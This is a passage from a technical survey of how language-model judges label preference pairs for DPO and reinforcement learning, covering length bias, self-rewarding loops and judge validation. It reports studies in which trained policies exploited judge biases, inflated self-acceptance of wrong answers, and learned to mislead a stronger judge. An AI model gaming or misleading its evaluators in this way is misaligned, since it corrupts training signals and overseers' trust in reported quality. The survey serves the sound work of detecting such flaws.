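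After training, the judge's agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Consistency between its two ways of judging rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so it still contradicted itself about a third of the time. Leaving out the DPO stage lowered human agreement by only 1.1 points, and the paper gives no separate results for order or length bias, so it is unclear how much bias the training removed. A judge can also be fully consistent and still biased, for example if it overrates markdown in both ways of judging.

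*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two responses and mark each as material or immaterial before choosing. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, where judges swayed by style score lower, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. It scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on RewardBench (86.1% against 86.7%) and almost 7 points lower on that benchmark's ordinary chat questions.

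## How do a judge's errors reach the trained model, and what catches them first?

A judge can mislabel pairs through random error or through bias. Random errors favour no particular kind of response, so over thousands of pairs they largely cancel out and only weaken the signal. A bias towards long answers favours the longer response in every pair, so the policy can learn it. A gap threshold works well against random errors but can strengthen the effect of a bias.

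### Why a threshold can't remove a length bias

The noisy-judge model used earlier needs one more term. Let the score gap between two responses be

$$g = \delta + \ell + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\delta)=4,\quad \mathrm{Var}(\ell)=1,\quad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)=2$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference in quality, $\ell$ is the part of the gap caused by the judge's bias toward longer answers, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The variances of 4 and 2 are the same as before. The calculation assumes that the three parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, that the length effect is proportional to the difference in length, and that the judge doesn't round its scores.

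The variances add up to 7. Under these assumptions, each part's average share of a known gap equals its share of the variance:

$$E[\delta \mid g] = \tfrac{4}{7}g, \qquad E[\ell \mid g] = \tfrac{1}{7}g, \qquad E[\varepsilon \mid g] = \tfrac{2}{7}g$$

On average, one seventh of any score gap comes from length, whether the gap is 1 point or 6. The number of points due to length therefore grows with the gap, and pairs with large gaps tend to have large differences in length.

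| Score gap | Correct labels | Average points from length | Pairs where the longer response is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.14 | 56% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.29 | 62% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.43 | 68% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.57 | 73% |

With no score-gap threshold, the longer response is chosen in 62% of pairs. A threshold of 2 raises that to 70%, and a threshold of 4 raises it to 78%. As the threshold rises, the labels become more accurate but also easier to predict from length alone.

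Noise contributes twice as much to a typical score gap as length does, but the noise in one pair is unrelated to the noise in the next, so the policy has no pattern to learn from it. Averaging many scores for each response would remove the noise and raise length's share of the gap from one seventh to one fifth.

The assumption that quality and length are independent is the least realistic, since longer answers are often better. If quality rises with length, selecting pairs with large score gaps favors longer answers even more strongly, though some of that preference is then justified.

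A limit on the length ratio, like the one in LLM-jp-4, restricts $\ell$ directly. If the limit removes every pair in which length changes the score gap by more than half a point, the variance of $\ell$ in this model falls from 1 to 0.08, and length supplies just over 1% of the average gap. But the limit discards 62% of the pairs before the threshold removes any. A developer also has to know which feature to limit.

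### Following a bias from the labels into the policy

Another option is to keep all the pairs and subtract an estimated length effect from each score. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested such corrections and their effect on trained policies. They used each reward model to score five responses to each of about 60,000 *UltraFeedback* prompts, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and trained two policies with DPO. They then repeated the process with a penalty of one reward point per 1,000 characters.

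The table shows results for the Gemma-2-9B policy. Lengths (in characters) and bold markers are averages over its MT-Bench answers, and win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of the labels | Longer response chosen | Length | Bold markers | Length-adjusted win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 1,323 | 14.8 | 48.4% | 40.2% |
| GRM (2B) | 55% | 1,538 | 21.2 | 58.8% | 57.2% |
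| GRM with length penalty | 26% | 1,194 | 18.3 | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| FsfairX (7B) | 63% | 1,612 | 18.6 | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 41% | 1,346 | 15.3 | 61.0% | 54.6% |
| INF (70B) | 51% | 1,669 | 19.8 | 59.0% | 61.5% |

The penalty changed only the labels, yet the policy's answers became 17% to 22% shorter, which is fairly direct evidence that a preference for length in the labels reaches the policy. With GRM, the penalty was too strong. It made the shorter response the winner in three quarters of the pairs, and the trained policy wrote shorter answers than it had before training.

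The INF row fits the pattern less well. INF chose the longer response in only 51% of pairs, yet its policy wrote the longest answers of all. Perhaps the longer responses it chose were longer by a wide margin, or perhaps DPO lengthens answers for other reasons as well. A developer can't rule out a length bias just by counting how often the longer response wins, because the average difference in length matters too.

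Correcting one feature can also disturb another. GRM's length penalty reduced bold text, probably because long answers contain more of it, but the policy's exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer.

Shinoda and colleagues' own, gentler method finds the neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks five surface features, including length and bold text, and fixes that activity at its typical values. With FsfairX, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 55.3% to 57.8%. The share of chosen responses that were the longer of the pair stayed at 63%, so the gain didn't come from a weaker preference for length.

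### When a model judges its own answers

In ordinary DPO, the judge labels the data once. Some developers instead let the policy judge its own answers, train it on the resulting pairs, and repeat. Any bias in one round then affects the responses used in the next.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this loop with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each response three times on a scale out of 5. The researchers averaged each response's scores and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

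| Stage | Average length | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings, as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of DPO | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The answers more than doubled in length while the model became a slightly better judge by the usual test. The win rates aren't adjusted for length, which Yuan and colleagues say may account for part of the increase. In a small blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, so longer answers probably don't explain all of the improvement.

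A later replication in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports that. Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, average length grew from 1,324 to 1,882, with nearly all of the increase in the first three rounds, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.7% to 19.9%.

A different problem was that the gap between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size over the four rounds. The policy's worst answers had improved along with its best ones, and the two had become similar.

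Their remedy is to take the rejected response from the original model whenever its worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst, and to look for better responses to use as the chosen ones from a temporary copy that has been trained further. Two rounds gave a length-adjusted win rate of 27.9%, though the answers were also longer, at 2,063 characters. Scoring with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge helped both methods, while a 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference.

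Score gaps also vanish when the judge gives too many responses full marks, which *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, calls score saturation. Reinforcement learning that compares responses within a group has nothing to learn from identical scores, and in DPO a tie usually produces no pair. Self-judging can push a model toward saturation. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model also chose between its own written judgments, and after one round of training it preferred the judgment that gave the higher score nearly every time. A judge trained on such choices learns to score generously.

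The clearest evidence of harm comes from a task with known answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, acted as judge by accepting or rejecting its own answers, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without written reasoning, and compared its answers with solutions that the judge never saw. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

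When Zhou used the known solutions to choose the winners instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient. So the judge's labels caused the inflation, not DPO itself.

Zhou also gives a formula for how bad this can get. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

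A judge with 20% accuracy can overstate the results by up to 80 points, and this one overstated them by 74. When a similar model could reason before answering and got 84% right, the overstatement was only 9 points. A self-judging loop is therefore most dangerous on prompts that the policy usually gets wrong.

Other judges caught few of these errors. In the run with the smallest effect, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B, and from 44% to 55% even for a panel of three models that all had to agree. Length filters would have missed the errors too, since the wrong answers that passed got shorter on average.

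Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%, because a wrong answer could then pass only if the judge independently made the same mistake. This method requires a question with one definite answer and a judge that can usually find it, so it is of little use for judging essays or advice.

Open-ended tasks have no hidden solutions to check against, but a stronger judge can be used instead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's scores, then used the small judges' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. When the small judges scored without reasoning, their scores for the policy kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's began to fall. Judges that reasoned first trained policies that gpt-oss-120b rated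 highly, but partly because those policies had learned to mislead it as well.

Reinforcement learning tests a judge more harshly than a single round of DPO does, because the policy keeps producing new responses for the judge to score. Validation can still understate how much the choice of judge matters. The judges with and without reasoning differed much less in their agreement with the large judge than the policies they trained differed from each other.

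### UltraFeedback, re-scored for safety

The model at the start of this section assumes that each response has one true quality. Real labels mix several qualities, and what looks like an error by one standard may be correct by another. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tested which standard the *UltraFeedback* labels follow. The researchers took 500 random pairs from the widely used version with a single chosen and rejected response per prompt, and scored them again in three ways:

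| Scorer | Agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, general quality | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, general quality | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score only | 45.2% |

The safety score comes from a part of ArmoRM that was trained on a separate dataset of safety judgments. The score agrees with the labels significantly less often than the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033). The researchers conclude that the results are consistent with labels that reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality.

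The results show that the labels follow general helpfulness much more closely than this measure of safety. A developer who validated the labels only against general reward models would not notice this difference.

The 45.2% agreement between the safety score and the labels doesn't show that the labels favour harmful answers. It is just 24 pairs short of half. Many chatbot prompts raise no safety issue, and on those the safety score may be close to random. If it were random on nine tenths of the pairs and opposed the label on the rest, agreement would be 45%. The safety score may also be biased, for example towards short or cautious answers. The comparison includes no human judgments, so it can't show which trade-off people would want. A stronger test would select the pairs where the responses raise a real safety issue and ask people which response should win.

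Raising the score-gap threshold won't remove every pair in which the preferred response is less safe. If a response is far more helpful but somewhat less safe, the overall gap will still be large.

### Agreement within a prompt

Developers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with human or reference scores over a whole dataset. This can be badly misleading for preference pairs, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. For example, a judge might give 9 to every answer to a question about the sky and 4 to every answer to a hard tax question. If the reference scores are also higher for the sky answers, the correlation may be excellent, but the judge can't produce any preference pairs because it scores all answers to the same prompt equally.

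Landesberg measured the difference on the Chatbot Arena prompts described earlier. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both. When GPT-5 gave two responses to the same prompt different scores, it scored the better one higher 68% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers that to 55%.

Rank correlations avoid the problem if a developer computes them separately for each prompt, but the treatment of ties then matters. Let $n_c$ be the number of pairs the judge puts in the right order, $n_d$ the number it reverses, $n_t$ the number it ties and $n_0$ the total. If the reference ranking has no ties, the two common versions of Kendall's tau are

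$$\tau_a = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_0}, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{n_0\,(n_0 - n_t)}}$$

Suppose people rank the four sky answers A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and three judges score them:

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Right | Reversed | Tied | Tau-a | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 7, 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Accept, accept, accept, reject | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9, 6, 7, 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

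The accept-or-reject judge ranks above the judge in the last row on tau-b but below it on tau-a. Gondara and colleagues found that tau-b overstates how well accept-or-reject scoring performs. With DeepSeek as the judge, accept-or-reject scoring did better than the 0 to 100 scale on tau-b (0.55 against 0.52) but worse on tau-a (0.22 against 0.38). They recommend tau-a for picking the best response, where ties are broken at random.

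Preference data differs slightly because developers usually discard ties instead of breaking them. The accept-or-reject judge supplies three correct pairs, while the judge in the last row supplies five correct pairs and one wrong one. Neither version of tau describes the choice between these judges well. It is more informative to apply the planned threshold and report the share of pairs kept and the share of those with the right label.

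### Human-verified samples

To find the share of labels that are right, a developer needs a sample that people have checked. The same sample can expose a bias if the developer compares pairs with similar score gaps. In the model with a length effect, a label with a gap of 2 is right 72% of the time if length added a point to the gap, and 96% of the time if length took a point away. So labels that are clearly less accurate when the longer response won are a sign of length bias. Two hundred checked pairs in each group would easily reveal a difference of 24 percentage points but could miss one of 5.

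The checkers also need to verify what a response says, not just judge how it reads. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code run before judging it. The annotators could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

The project also used the human labels to decide what to label next. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-verified pairs. For every pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from an unlabelled pool. For pairs it got right they retrieved fewer, depending on its confidence $p$ in the correct answer:

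$$k = \lceil 8\,(1-p) \rceil$$

A correct answer at 60% confidence added four more pairs, and one at 90% added one. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt. This focuses labelling on the kinds of pairs where the model makes errors, whereas a random sample would contain mostly pairs it already handles well.

### Benchmarks and trial runs

Using a published benchmark takes less work than building a human-verified sample, but a judge's benchmark score may be a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality. In the *AIR* comparison from the opening section, the prompted judge had the lower RewardBench score, but its labels trained the policy that did better on every benchmark used to test the policies. *AIR* suggests that RewardBench undervalues judges that write out their scores.

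Results from reward models are similar. In Shinoda and colleagues' tests, INF scored 96.6% on RewardBench and GRM scored 89.0%, yet the Gemma policies trained on the two models' labels had almost the same length-adjusted win rate. When the Skywork team compared 31 open reward models, an increase from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably come with higher scores on seven newer benchmarks.

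Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, tried to build a test that predicts training results. Their Preference Proxy Evaluations contain 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts that each have 32 responses and a known correct answer. They checked 12 measures against the performance of models they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This check makes their benchmark a better starting point than RewardBench, although a policy trained with DPO on filtered pairs may respond differently. The 32 responses per prompt also show how a judge ranks many answers to the same question.

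Any fixed test can also miss the prompts on which a particular judge fails. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for cases where reward models disagree. They put ten reward models on a common scale and, for every two models, picked the ten response pairs on which the models' score gaps differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which model was right in each of the resulting 450 cases.

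The ranking differed sharply from the one on RewardBench 2. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters came first, agreeing with Claude in 92% of its cases, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series came last with 25%. The cases were chosen to be contentious, so 25% is not the model's general accuracy, and Claude's preferences influenced the result. A developer could select cases the same way with two candidate judges and have people judge the pairs on which they disagree.

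Testing the judge alone still leaves out the policy being trained. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) showed that auditing the judge together with the starting policy could predict which of the judge's flaws reinforcement learning would exploit first. For DPO, the closest equivalent is a trial run on a few thousand pairs, followed by a check for longer or more heavily formatted answers. Any improvement in the answers should be measured with human ratings or questions with known answers, since Zhou's results suggest that a second judge may share the first one's mistakes.
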